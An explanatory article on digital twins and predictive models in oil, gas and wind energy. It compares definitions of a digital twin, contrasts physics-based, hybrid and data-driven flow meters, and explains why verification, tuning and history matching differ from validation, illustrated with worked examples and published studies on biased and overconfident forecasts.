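# Digital twins and predictive models in the energy sector: validation, biased forecasts and trustworthiness

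## Digital twins and the predictive models inside them

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical asset, such as an oil well, a production platform or a wind farm. Engineers keep it up to date with data from that asset and use it to predict how the asset will behave and decide how to respond. *Quality Assurance of Digital Twins*, by Eriksson at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, traces the idea to David Gelernter's 1991 book *Mirror Worlds*. The name came later, from technology planning at NASA around 2010, and much of the early work tracked wear on individual airframes and aircraft engines. The term has since spread to many other industries and is now used more loosely.

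### Two definitions

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model that mimics a real system, is updated with data from that system, can predict beyond the available data, and informs decisions. The report particularly emphasizes the two-way exchange in which measurements flow from the asset to the model and decisions flow back.

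The link from the model back to the physical system need not be automatic. An engineer can close the loop by reading a forecast and changing a setting. Updates can also be infrequent, and the National Academies count an aircraft-engine model that receives new data after each flight as a digital twin. Willcox and Segundo point out in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that an exact replica is not always necessary or even desirable, because the decision the model supports determines how much detail it needs.

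*Digital Twin (official)* (2025), which the UK government published on 29 October, sets a stricter definition. A twin must represent a single known physical entity, be based on physical parameters and come with written assumptions. It must also have a validation envelope, the range of operating conditions within which the model has been shown to be accurate enough. Inside that envelope it must mimic its counterpart "without statistical bias", which the government explains as outputs whose distribution centres on the true value. The asset must stay safe if it loses its connection to the twin, so a twin may advise a control system, but safe operation must not depend on the twin.

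Both definitions exclude systems that are often called digital twins. An ordinary pump simulation, however good, describes any pump of that design and takes no data from the one on the platform. A dashboard displays measurements but predicts nothing. A model with a one-way data feed follows the asset but sends nothing back to change how it runs. San, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems*, call such systems digital shadows or digital models.

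Sources differ on what counts as a digital twin. *Digital Twins in Wind Energy* (2023) calls a model that exists before the wind farm does a "standalone" twin. San and colleagues use the same label but say such a model is not a true twin. The UK government assigns states to twins, so one that engineers have cut off from its asset to run what-if studies is still a twin, provided they record it as "disconnected". DNV's definition requires integrated models and data that calculate the asset's state and support decisions, but it does not mention prediction. A good monitoring model can therefore meet DNV's definition but not the National Academies'.

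### Three awkward cases

The first example is a reservoir model that engineers update once a year. A reservoir is a body of porous rock that holds oil, gas and water, which reach the surface through drilled wells. Engineers simulate how these fluids move through the rock, adjust the simulation to match past production and forecast how much more the field will produce. Companies report new estimates of recoverable volumes for each national budget round under the *Guidelines for Reporting Petroleum Resources* from Sokkeldirektoratet, Norway's offshore regulator. They must explain any change of more than 5% in the total, and for larger changes in reserves they must state whether the cause was a development decision, a well or an updated model.

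Whether such a model is a twin depends on the decision it is used for. The UK condition is a timeframe "appropriate for the required decisions", and the National Academies also accept slow loops. A model updated once a year can therefore be a twin for choosing where to drill next year, but it is too out of date to be one for setting a well's valves this afternoon.

Suppose a company trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, on sensor records from 400 pumps to flag those likely to fail within a month. Maintenance crews act on its predictions, but it doesn't represent any particular pump. The UK definition accepts a statistical model only if its developers trained it on data from the specific counterpart or on a physics-based representation of that counterpart. The definition also allows for a shared template from which each manufactured item gets its own twin, and the classifier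 could serve as that template. If engineers fit the classifier further to one pump's history and keep feeding it that pump's readings, it becomes close to a twin of that pump.

Using fleet data does not disqualify a model as a digital twin, since NASA's early definition listed fleet history among a twin's inputs. The distinction between a fleet and an individual machine still matters in practice, because fleet accuracy is an average over 400 machines and can be high even if the classifier is nearly always wrong on one of them.

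The hardest case is a twin whose forecasts prove biased. Suppose that each month a well's twin forecasts 1,000 cubic metres of oil a day, with a stated range of 700 to 1,300, and the measured rate is always near 800. By the National Academies' definition this is a bad twin, while under the strict UK wording it does not count as a twin.

One argument for the strict wording is that a name that guaranteed freedom from bias would let other engineers build on a twin with known assurance. The UK government wants twins that engineers can connect to one another and use in safety cases, the documented arguments that an installation is safe to run. If the well's twin predicts values 25% too high, a pipeline twin that uses its output will also predict too high, and nobody who inspects only the pipeline twin will see why.

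Calling a model a digital twin does not guarantee that its forecasts are unbiased. If the term covered only unbiased models, nobody could say whether a model was a twin until enough outcomes had accumulated to reveal any bias, which can take years for a reservoir forecast. The share of digital twins found to be biased would also always be zero, because any biased model would no longer count as one.

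The wording is also hard to apply, because bias is a property of many forecasts taken together, and almost no single forecast has a distribution centred exactly on the truth. The government therefore allows a relaxed version, in which the distribution need only contain the true value within a stated percentile. It equates this with there being no substantial over- or underestimate, but a forecast can pass the relaxed test and still be substantially too high or too low. The forecast for the well above can pass every month, since 800 lies between 700 and 1,300, even though it is 25% too high each time.

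Freedom from bias works better as a standard for judging digital twins than as part of their definition. A model of one asset that engineers update with its data and use for prediction and decisions is a digital twin even if its forecasts are poor, and only measurement can show how poor they are. The UK definition is still useful because, unlike the American one, it requires developers to write down the envelope and the tolerance, which are needed to judge whether a twin meets the standard.

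### One valve, three kinds of model

A digital twin's predictions come from a model inside it, and these models fall into three families. For example, the families differ in how they predict the flow through a choke, an adjustable valve that controls how fast a well produces. Operators want to know how much oil, gas and water passes through the choke, but this is hard to measure because the three are mixed together.

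One way to measure a well's flow rates is to route the well for a time through a test separator, a vessel that splits the stream so that instruments can measure each part. Such a test yields a single observation, the average over a stable interval, according to *Text-Informed Training Data Filtering for Enhanced Virtual Flow Meter Performance* (Nesland, Grimstad and colleagues, 2026). Another way is to use a multiphase flow meter, which the Alaska Oil and Gas Conservation Commission describes as measuring the oil, gas and water rates with or without partly separating the stream. The well doesn't have to be diverted, but the measurement is less accurate. EURAMET's *Multiphase flow metrology in oil and gas production* puts the uncertainty of typical systems at 20% or more. A third option is a virtual flow meter, a model that estimates the rates from pressures, temperatures and valve positions.

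Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020), in *Developing a Hybrid Data-Driven, Mechanistic Virtual Flow Meter*, built all three kinds for wells on Edvard Grieg, a Norwegian platform. Their physics-based model rests on an equation for the mass flowing through the valve:

m = N × C(z) × Y × √(ρ × (p₁ − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures before and after the choke, ρ is the density of the mixture and N is a constant. C(z) describes how much the valve lets through when its opening is z, and Y corrects for the behaviour of the gas. The oil rate is m multiplied by oil's share of the mass and divided by oil's density. The equations describe some behaviour that therefore need not be learned from data. For instance, once the pressure drop exceeds a critical fraction of p₁, the terms in p₂ cancel, so lowering the downstream pressure further does not increase the oil flow. The model has only three adjustable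 parameters: the densities of oil and water, and a factor that scales C.

The data-driven model replaces the flow equation with a neural network, a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable weights that have no physical meaning. The network calculates an oil rate from the pressures, temperatures, valve opening, and gas and oil shares. In the hybrid model, Hotvedt and colleagues kept the equation but used a smaller network to calculate C from the gas and oil shares as well as the valve opening. In principle, this lets the data correct the part of the physics that engineers know least well.

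Developers set the adjustable numbers in any of these models using training data, which are past records of both the inputs and the flow rate. An optimiser changes the numbers until the model's estimates are close to the recorded rates. A flexible model can fit these records very well and still predict badly, because it can reproduce quirks specific to them. Developers therefore hold back some records from the fitting, called test data, and measure the model's error on those.

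Hotvedt and colleagues had 1,248 days of production data from 10 wells, which they condensed to between 612 and 2,175 steady-state points per well. They used 75% for training and 25% for testing, and set aside part of the training data to choose settings such as the learning rate. Machine-learning researchers call this part a validation set, but using it is not validation in the engineering sense, which means checking predictions against independent measurements of the asset for a stated use.

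About 70% of the test points fell within 20% of the measured rate, compared with almost 90% in other studies. The data-driven model failed badly on one well that had operated very differently in the test period than in the training period, but the two models that included physics did not. The hybrid had the lowest error on some wells, but the physics-based model was more consistent across all ten, which suggests that the engineers' original valve curve was already good. All these errors are relative to a multiphase meter, so some of the disagreement may come from the meter's own error.

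Nobody knows the true flow in a real well, so real data cannot show why a model fails. Hotvedt, Grimstad and colleagues (2021), in *When is gray-box modeling advantageous for virtual flow metering?*, therefore generated artificial data from a simulated choke and gave the physics-based model a deliberately wrong valve curve. In two scenarios, they trained each model on the earlier part of a simulated well's life and tested it on the later part. In the first, the reservoir pressure falls and operators open the choke step by step to compensate. In the second, the choke stays fully open while the share of gas rises. The table gives the average size of the test error, in units of flow.

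| Model | Falling pressure, choke opening | Rising gas, choke fully open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, wrong valve curve | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| Hybrid, network corrects the valve curve | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Hybrid, network corrects the final estimate | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Data-driven | 2.8 | 12.7 |

The ranking almost reverses. The wrong curve makes the physics-based model very inaccurate when the valve moves but does little harm when the valve stays put. The National Academies advise building a twin around data where they are plentiful and cover the conditions of use, and around a mathematical model where predictions must extend beyond the data. That advice is sensible, but in the experiment the better choice also depends on where the physics is wrong, which a developer seldom knows beforehand. Hotvedt and colleagues concede that it is difficult to pick the best model before training.

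### Forecasts as ranges

Petroleum companies state important forecasts as ranges because a single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the P10 value, a 50% chance of falling below P50 and a 90% chance of falling below P90. In an example from DNV's *Terminology explained*, a field has a 90% chance of yielding at least 50 million barrels and a 10% chance of yielding at least 70 million, so its P10 is 50 million and its P90 is 70 million.

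DNV and Sokkeldirektoratet reverse those two labels because they count the chance of exceeding a value. The volumes are the same under either convention, but anyone comparing two forecasts has to find out which convention each company used. The P50 is the median, which equals the mean only when the distribution is symmetrical or nearly so. Norwegian companies that calculate their base estimate probabilistically must report the mean, so the base estimate lies above the P50 for a field with a small chance of a very large volume.

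### From monitoring to control

The damage a wrong forecast can do depends on what people let the model do with it. San and colleagues rank twins by capability on a scale from 0 to 5, and *Standalone, Descriptive, and Predictive Digital Twin of an Onshore Wind Farm* (2023) illustrates the scale with turbines. Level 0 is a standalone model with no live connection. A descriptive twin uses measurements to show the farm's current state. A diagnostic twin analyses them to find faults and guide maintenance, and a predictive twin forecasts future states, such as how much power the farm will be able to sell. A prescriptive twin compares what-if scenarios and recommends an action. An autonomous twin carries out the action, for example by steering the turbines' wakes across the farm.

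A virtual flow meter is descriptive in San and colleagues' scheme because it estimates today's flow rate. It "predicts" only in the statistical sense of estimating a quantity that hasn't been measured. It becomes part of a predictive twin when engineers use it to forecast next month's rate, and of a prescriptive twin when it helps rank choke settings. The scale classifies twins by what they do, not by how accurate they are, so even an autonomous twin can be wrong, with no person to catch the error before it affects the valve. The UK clause on control is relevant here because it requires the asset to remain safe without the twin.

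San and colleagues place the energy sector mainly at the diagnostic and predictive levels. They place the process industries further along, at semi-autonomous operation, though this relies mostly on fixed rules and conventional controllers.

### What companies deployed in 2026

Announcements from 2026 broadly fit that placement, but they mix facts about deployment with claims about benefit. The National Academies' committee heard in several sessions that digital twins have more publicity than evidence of success, and trade press coverage partly explains why.

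Offshore Engineer's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Abu Dhabi's national oil company was using an AI-enabled operations centre across more than 120 drilling rigs, with software from the oilfield-services company SLB. The system gathers live rig data in one place and warns engineers of developing problems, which makes it descriptive and diagnostic. The article does not call it a digital twin. It credits the system with cutting engineering effort by 30–40%, shortening incident response by 4 to 12 hours and avoiding up to one or two days of rig downtime. Others could check the deployment itself, but the savings are harder to use because the article gives no baseline or method for them and no count of false or missed warnings.

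Aker BP, a Norwegian operator, made a similar move in June. It is extending a computer-vision system from the supplier DrillDocs across its offshore drilling fleet to spot unstable wellbores and reduce lost time, according to World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026). The decision to extend a tool the company already uses is some evidence that the tool is useful, but it doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

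Woodside, an Australian operator, puts the return from its AI-optimised maintenance at tens of millions over the life of the asset, according to iTnews' *Woodside Energy reveals financial ROI for its AI-optimised maintenance*. This figure deserves more weight than a supplier's marketing claims because an operator knows its own costs better. However, it is still a company's account of its own investment, and money saved only indirectly measures whether the predictions were right.

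Announcements of planned work provide even less evidence. Offshore Engineer's *NMC Energy Turns to Digital Twins to Cut Decom Costs* (November 2026) describes a partnership between a decommissioning contractor and the technology provider eserv to use digital twins in dismantling offshore installations. Both companies have a service to sell, and the lower costs in the headline are a goal of the partnership.

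## Verification, tuning and validation

Comparing a digital twin's predictions with measurements tests the twin more directly than calculating cost savings does, but the significance of a close match depends on where the measurements came from. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Tuning means adjusting the model's parameters until it reproduces past data. Validation means checking the model's predictions for a stated use against independent measurements of the real asset.

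The physics-based choke model calculates a well's flow from the pressures on either side of a valve. An engineer verifies it by calculating the flow by hand for a few pressures and valve openings and comparing the results with the program's. Larger simulations solve their equations approximately on a grid, so the engineer also repeats a run on a finer grid to see whether the answer changes. Neither check requires data from the well. To tune the model, the engineer adjusts the valve coefficient until the calculated flow rates agree with the recorded ones. Validation requires measurements that were not used for tuning and do not share the errors of those that were.

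### A meter that reads 5% low

Suppose a well produces 1,000 cubic metres of oil a day, but its flow meter always reads 5% low, so the records show 950. The engineers have programmed the choke equation correctly, and the equation describes this valve exactly. With the right valve coefficient, the model calculates 1,000, which looks too high, so the optimiser multiplies the coefficient by 0.95. Because the calculated flow is proportional to the coefficient, this removes the disagreement at every pressure and valve opening. The model has now passed verification and tuning and matches the whole history, but it underestimates the well's production by 50 cubic metres a day.

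Holding back some of the records for testing does not expose the meter's error. If the engineers tune the model on two years of data and test it on a third, the test error is zero because the meter reads 5% low in the third year too. The same happens when machine-learning developers split one meter's records into training and test data.

An independent well test can expose the error. The engineers route the well through a test separator, which has its own instruments, and measure 1,000. The model predicts 950, so it fails if they need it to be within 2%. That failure alone doesn't show whether the meter, the valve coefficient or the separator is at fault. But if the meter keeps running during the test, the engineers can compare its reading directly with the separator's. The valve can't cause a difference between two instruments that measure the same flow, so if the readings differ, one of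 the instruments must be wrong. Checking each against a reference standard will show which.

The well test has to be accurate enough to reveal an error of this size. If its random error is 5%, a single test is weak evidence, but the average of 16 tests has a random error of about 5% ÷ √16, or 1.25%. Averaging does not reduce a systematic error in the separator. A test also stops being independent once engineers tune the model to it, so they need to set some tests aside or run new ones.

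The error can also affect other decisions. Sand in the stream wears down a choke and raises its true coefficient, so engineers can watch the tuned coefficient for signs of wear. If wear has raised the true value by 5%, tuning to the faulty meter gives 1.05 × 0.95, or 99.75% of the original value, which makes the worn choke look almost new.

In a simulation experiment, systematic flow measurement errors considerably affected the tuning of two models, while random errors had an insignificant effect. *Effect of systematic and random flow measurement errors on history matching* (2019) describes tuning an oil reservoir model to 14 sets of production data with errors of up to 10%, and a wet-gas model to 23 sets with errors of up to 20%. A systematic error shifts every measurement the same way, so it does not cancel out over many of them as random errors tend to.

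Many wells have no meter of their own. Sadri and Shariatipour explain in *Mitigating Allocation and Hydrocarbon Accounting Uncertainty Using More Frequent Flow Test Data* that engineers in many oil and gas fields still test each well only occasionally and estimate its flow between tests by allocation, dividing a shared total among the wells. These estimates are typically very uncertain. A well's recorded history can therefore consist mostly of another model's output, so matching it does not validate a model.

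### Valid for which use?

*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) starts from the Society for Computer Simulation's 1979 definition of model validation. Under this definition, a model must have "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application" within its domain of applicability. A model used outside that domain or for another purpose must be validated again.

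The choke model tuned to the faulty meter shows why a model's intended use matters. Its 5% error is harmless if engineers only want to know whether a well has stopped flowing, but serious if two companies use the model to divide the revenue from a shared pipeline. The model may be good enough for deciding whether to open the valve further, because it is 5% low at both settings, so it predicts the percentage gain correctly. Mertens and Denil cite a similar idea from the simulation textbook author Law, who considers a model valid if it leads to decisions like those that experiments on the real system would support.

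Validation also applies only to the quantity tested, because a model can estimate the total liquid rate well and still get the split between oil and water wrong. A usable validation claim might therefore be: "For this well, at valve openings between 30% and 70%, the estimated daily oil rate was within 5% of the separator measurement in 18 of 20 tests." This claim doesn't cover the gas rate, a neighbouring well or next year's production.

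### Wrong parameters or a wrong model

Statisticians often describe the relation between a model and its data with an equation that Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2001. In a simplified form, it is:

measurement = model(inputs, parameters) + model discrepancy + noise

or, in symbols, y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

The inputs x are known conditions, such as pressures and valve opening. The parameters θ are fixed but uncertain numbers, such as the valve coefficient. The discrepancy δ(x) is the error that remains even with the best parameter values, because the model leaves out or simplifies some of the physics. It depends on the inputs, so it can be small at one valve opening and large at another. The noise ε is random measurement error that averages out to zero. The error of a meter that always reads low does not average out, so unless the engineers add a separate term for it, tuning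 will adjust the parameters or the discrepancy to fit it.

Data alone often cannot separate wrong parameters from a wrong model. Suppose a simplified choke model calculates flow as k × s, where k is the valve coefficient and s combines the pressures and density. Tests at s = 10, 20 and 30 give flows of 11, 22 and 33. A perfect model with k = 1.1 fits these results exactly, but so does a model with k = 1.0 and discrepancies of 1, 2 and 3 between its output and the true flow. In general, for any choice of parameters, some discrepancy makes up the difference, and more tests under the same conditions only determine the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy more precisely.

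The choice of explanation matters when engineers predict beyond the tested range. At s = 40, the first explanation gives a flow of 44. The second also gives 44 if the discrepancy keeps growing, but 43 if it levels off at 3. To choose between the explanations, engineers need other information, such as a laboratory measurement of the valve coefficient, physical reasons to expect a small discrepancy, or a test at s = 40.

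Developers can also learn the discrepancy from data, as Hotvedt and colleagues did in the hybrid model that uses a network to correct the final estimate. In their rising-gas simulation, however, that model predicted much less accurately than the physics model without the correction, so a correction that fits past data can make later predictions worse.

Many reservoir studies leave the discrepancy out. Evensen writes in *Formulating the history matching problem with consistent error statistics* that it is common to assume a perfect reservoir model whose only errors are in its fixed parameters, and he calls this formulation flawed. Christie, Pickup and colleagues explain in *Use of solution error models in history matching* that engineers have to run a simulation many times, so they simplify the physics or use a coarser grid to save computing time. These shortcuts can bias the simulation, and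 tuning then biases the parameters to compensate. More data may not help. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) demonstrates that engineers risk understating uncertainty when they fit inaccurate models to large numbers of field measurements.

### How history matching works

History matching is the petroleum industry's name for tuning a reservoir model. The model divides the reservoir into a grid of blocks. Each block has a porosity (the share of the rock that is open space), a permeability (how easily fluids pass through), a pressure and a mixture of oil, gas and water. Kathrada (2009), in *Uncertainty Evaluation of Reservoir Simulation Models using Particle Swarms and Hierarchical Clustering*, explains that the flow between blocks follows from Darcy's law, which the engineer Henry Darcy based on experiments with water filters in 1856. For one fluid moving in a straight line, it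 is:

q = k × A × (p₁ − p₂) / (μ × L)

Here q is the flow rate, k the permeability, A the cross-sectional area, μ the fluid's viscosity and L the distance over which the pressure falls from p₁ to p₂.

Engineers first identify the decision the forecast will support, then choose the parameters they are least sure of and give each a plausible range. Some of these parameters are hard to measure. For models of hydraulic fracturing, *The A to Z Guide to Accelerating Continuous Improvement with ResFrac* (2022) gives the example of the rock's effective resistance to cracking, which engineers adjust until the simulated fractures match the observed ones.

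Next, the engineers simulate the years of production that have already happened and compare the results with the recorded rates and pressures. They combine the differences into a single number called the misfit. Christie, in *Multi-Objective Optimisation Techniques in Reservoir Simulation*, uses a common form:

M = Σ (observed − simulated)² / 2σ²

The σ is the size of error the engineers expect, which Christie sets at 3% of the observed rate. A simulated rate that is 3% off adds 0.5 to the misfit, and one that is 6% off adds 2. The engineers change the parameters and rerun the simulation until the misfit is acceptably small. Kathrada notes that this can take months by hand, so engineers also use optimisation software to search for good values. They then run the matched model forward to produce a forecast.

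When engineers match a reservoir model to production records, they usually force the simulated wells to produce one of the recorded quantities, such as the total liquid rate. Oil & Gas Journal's *History matching helps validate reservoir simulation models* points out that the model will reproduce that quantity as long as the simulated reservoir has enough energy and its fluids can move. Agreement on that quantity is therefore weak evidence of a good match, and engineers have to judge the match from the pressures and the proportions of oil, gas and water.

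More than one reservoir model can match those quantities well. In Darcy's law, doubling the permeability and halving the cross-section leaves the flow unchanged. Two such reservoirs could be indistinguishable from their early production, even though the narrower one holds half as much oil and injected water would reach its producing well in about half the time.

### Close matches with poor forecasts

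Tavassoli, Carter and King of Imperial College London tested this problem in *Errors in History Matching* (2004). They used an artificial reservoir because its true properties are known. According to Wahab's thesis *Construction of the Midge History Match Model* (2010), which Carter supervised, the researchers generated many versions of the reservoir, treated one as the truth, and looked for the versions that best matched its production and those that best matched its properties. They found that a version that matched production well did not necessarily have the right properties and could therefore forecast badly. They concluded that conventional history matching cannot in practice guarantee finding the true model.

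Their reservoir, now known as the Imperial College fault model, is very simple. Kathrada describes it as a vertical slice 1,000 feet wide and 60 feet thick, with six alternating layers of good and poor sand. A fault in the middle shifts the layers on one side up or down relative to those on the other. Water enters through a well at one end and pushes oil towards a well at the other. Only three numbers are unknown: the size of the shift, called the fault's throw, and the permeability of each type of sand. Christie studied the same problem using a database of 159,661 models spread evenly across the possible values.

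Kathrada repeated the exercise with a different search method. The search ran up to 1,000 simulations to match three years of monthly oil and water rates, and Kathrada kept two more years for testing the forecasts. Kathrada accepted any model with a misfit score below 3, a limit chosen by eye, and selected ten distinct matches. The table compares three of them with the truth. Permeability is in millidarcies (mD), and a misfit score of 0 is a perfect match.

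| Model | Fault throw (feet) | Good sand (mD) | Poor sand (mD) | Misfit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reservoir | 10.4 | 131.6 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Best of the ten matches | 19.58 | 129.53 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Match with the most accurate throw | 11.13 | 130.98 | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Match with the smallest throw | 6.47 | 124.96 | 4.14 | 2.88 |

The model that best fits the history has nearly twice the true fault throw, while a model with almost the right throw fits less well. Late in the two-year forecast, even the ten models together failed to follow the true oil and water rates.

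The true parameter values would have given a perfect match, so a longer search might have found them, and Kathrada says the method could have got closer. This is little help for real fields, where measurement noise and model discrepancy prevent even the true values from matching perfectly. Kathrada generated the "truth" with the same kind of simulation used for the matching, so the forecasts went wrong even though the model's equations had no discrepancy.

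Wahab found a similar problem in a larger model, a simplified version of one that BP had used to manage a reservoir. It had 18 regions, and Wahab varied the porosity and permeability of one region at a time. Three versions gave what Wahab calls a "perfect" match to the first 4,000 days, but their forecasts for the next 6,000 days differed. Their porosities were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22 (the true value was 0.20), and their permeabilities were between 18 and 30 (the true value was 40).

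The Imperial College group continued the work. In *An analysis of history matching errors*, Tavassoli, Carter and King (2005) examined each of the three unknowns while holding the other two fixed. In *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* ("calibrated" here means tuned), Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006) challenged the assumption that a model tuned to measurements will have at least some ability to predict.

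A later thesis supervised by King, Tabassum Tinni's *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* (2020), examined when a good match leads to a good forecast. The forecast was generally good if water breakthrough, the moment when water first reaches the producing well, happened during the matched period in both the true reservoir and the model. This makes physical sense because the arrival time indicates how much rock the water had to cross, whereas early oil rates do not. Tabassum Tinni also found that a moderately bad match sometimes gave a good forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecast extended.

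Mohamed (2011), in *Novel Sampling Techniques for Reservoir History Matching Optimisation and Uncertainty Quantification*, had more encouraging results with a real field. Mohamed matched a model of Teal South, a small reservoir in the Gulf of Mexico, to the first 181 days of oil production, which supplied only 6 of the 41 measurements. The remaining three years were kept for testing. The best models followed the oil rate reasonably well in both periods. Water production began after the oil rate peaked on day 80 and was steady for most of the record, so breakthrough probably fell within the matched period, as Tabassum Tinni's result would require. However, Mohamed made the simulation follow the recorded total liquid rate. If this continued through the test years, the models only had to predict oil's share of the liquid, which is easier than forecasting the total as well.

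Predicting what happens under new conditions is a harder test for a model than predicting later data from the same well. *Direct comparison of numerical simulations and experiments of CO₂ injection and migration* (2023) tuned three models to an experiment that injected carbon dioxide into a tank of sand, then applied them to a much longer injection in the same tank and to a second tank with a different arrangement of sand. In the longer injection, the models agreed well with the experiment overall, but a simulation also carried water containing dissolved carbon dioxide to one edge of the tank, which did not happen in the experiment. The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers had already seen that the trapped gas did not fit the models' settings for how strongly the sand resists gas entering its pores, and they changed those settings before running the simulation.

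History matching is still useful, because a poor match is a good reason to distrust a model. According to an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, a good match does not ensure a reliable forecast, but forecasting without a reasonable match is reckless and probably meaningless.

### Validating a twin that keeps changing

Engineers can validate an ordinary design model once, but a digital twin's validation can become outdated. Wear and repairs change the asset, and retuning changes the twin's parameters. The National Academies therefore conclude that verification, validation and uncertainty assessment must be continual and respond to changes in the asset, the model, the data and the decision the twin supports.

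To validate a twin, engineers have to record its prediction first, compare it with the new measurement, and only then use that measurement for tuning. If they retune the twin to this week's measurements and then compare it with those same measurements, they learn only how well the tuning worked.

Mertens and Denil propose a routine for validating and retuning a digital twin while the machine operates normally, since its owners can rarely stop it for special experiments. Software records a period of operation, simulates the same period and calculates the difference between the two. If the difference exceeds a threshold, an optimiser retunes the model's parameters. If retuning cannot restore the match, the structure of the machine has changed and the engineers need a different model.

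They measure the difference in several ways. In these formulas P is a prediction, D is the matching measurement and N is the number of points:

- The root mean square error is √(Σ(P − D)² / N). It has the same units as the measurement and gives extra weight to large errors.
- The normalised distance at each point is |P − D| / σ, where σ is the spread of repeated simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Mertens and Denil use both the mean of these distances and a "total", which is the square root of their mean square.
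- The relative error at each point is |D − P| / |P|. They use both its average over time and its maximum.

The normalised distance and the relative error become unstable when their denominator is close to zero, so Mertens and Denil leave out such points. All these metrics also discard the direction of the error. A twin that is always 50 cubic metres too high has the same root mean square error as one that is 50 too high on half the days and 50 too low on the rest. To detect bias, engineers also need the average of P − D, which is 50 for the first twin and zero for the second.

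Mertens and Denil tested the routine on a laboratory-scale harbour crane, about 50 by 70 centimetres, that moves a small container from side to side. They set each threshold at the highest value seen in ten normal runs. They wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would slow the crane, but could not tighten and loosen its screws repeatably. Instead, they left the crane unchanged and raised the top speed in the model by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, with ten runs at each setting. The table shows the smallest speed error that each metric detected.

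| Metric | Position | Speed | Swing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean normalised distance | 10% | 10% | Unreliable below 20% |
| Total normalised distance | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Unreliable |
| Maximum relative error | Unreliable | Large errors only | Large errors only |

All the metrics had worked in an earlier simulation-only test with a rope of the wrong length. Success in simulation therefore did not reliably predict which metrics would work on the real crane. Mertens and Denil suspect that their method contributed to this mismatch, because raising the top speed in the model also changed the path the controller planned, and the new path may have needed new thresholds.

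Their method of setting thresholds would also cause many false alarms in continuous use. If an eleventh run is as normal as the first ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of producing the highest value so far. A twin that checked one such threshold every hour would raise about two false alarms a day. Mertens and Denil acknowledge that a lower threshold catches smaller changes but triggers more unnecessary retuning. They also describe related work by Lugaresi and colleagues, who used separate thresholds for a warning and a failure.

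Retuning worked only moderately well. The crane's measured top speed averaged 0.282 metres per second. When the optimiser started from the planned speed, its estimates averaged 0.294, about 4% too high, although Mertens and Denil give the error as 2.4%. After seeing that the crane was running slower than expected, they started the optimiser from 90% of the planned speed, and its estimates averaged 0.279, about 1% too low. They concede that reading the top speed directly from the measurements would have been simpler. This is rarely possible for a reservoir, because nobody can measure the permeability of all its rock.

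Like the well with the faulty meter, the routine is also vulnerable to sensor errors, because the crane's own sensors supply the data for both the comparison and the retuning. If a sensor begins to read 5% low, the software will detect a change, retune the model to the false readings and report a good match again. Continual validation of a well's twin therefore needs occasional measurements from a separate instrument.

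The National Academies found large gaps in what engineers can currently do, and called for research on continual verification and validation, on predictions outside the conditions already tested, and on how much of the checking can run automatically while a twin is in use. They also found no common standards for reporting such checks and little attention to maintaining twins after deployment. Methods for assessing a model's accuracy are mature for some equations that describe a single kind of physics, but less mature for models learned from data and for systems that combine several components. A twin that connects a reservoir simulation to a data-driven flow model for each well has both difficulties.

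## Forecasts that are biased or overconfident

Continual validation gives engineers a growing record of predictions and outcomes. Any single miss could be bad luck, but the full record can reveal two persistent faults, bias and overconfidence. Forecasts are biased if they are systematically too high or too low, so that their errors do not average out. They are overconfident if their stated ranges are so narrow that outcomes fall outside them more often than claimed.

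### Measuring the two faults

The average error, which reveals bias in a twin's predictions, does the same for a set of n forecasts:

mean error = Σ(forecast − outcome) / n

For production forecasts, a positive result means the forecaster is optimistic. The measure of overconfidence is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range:

coverage = (number of outcomes between P10 and P90) / n

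By the definitions of P10 and P90, coverage should be about 80%.

Suppose ten wells turn out to produce 70, 82, 88, 94, 98, 102, 106, 112, 118 and 130 cubic metres of oil a day, an average of 100. The table compares four forecasters who each used a single forecast for all ten wells.

| Forecaster | Forecast | P10 to P90 | Mean error | Below P10 | Inside | Above P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
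| Calibrated | 100 | 80 to 120 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Overconfident, not biased | 100 | 95 to 105 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Biased, with a wide range | 115 | 85 to 145 | +15 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Biased, with a narrower range | 115 | 95 to 135 | +15 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The forecaster with the wide range has the right coverage despite the bias, and the only hint of the bias is that no outcome is above P90. The last forecaster's range is exactly as wide as the calibrated forecaster's, but only six wells fall within it because it is too high. Low coverage therefore doesn't prove that ranges are too narrow. To check whether they are, an analyst has to subtract the average error from every forecast and recount the outcomes that fall within the ranges.

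### Norwegian oil fields

Measuring these faults requires many forecasts with ranges that companies wrote down before they knew the outcome. Oil companies usually keep such forecasts secret, but operators in Norway must include them in their yearly reports to the regulator. In 2020, Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues used these confidential forecasts in *Production Forecasting*, the first public study of how good probabilistic production forecasts are. They used the forecast made for each field at the final investment decision, when the companies commit to developing it.

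Engineers made these forecasts with simulators and their own judgement, not with digital twins, before the field had produced any oil, so there was no production history to match. The forecasts are only indirect evidence about machine-learning twins, which learn from operating data and can pick up a bias from that data instead. The Norwegian record is still useful because it covers dozens of assets, each with a range that someone committed to in advance.

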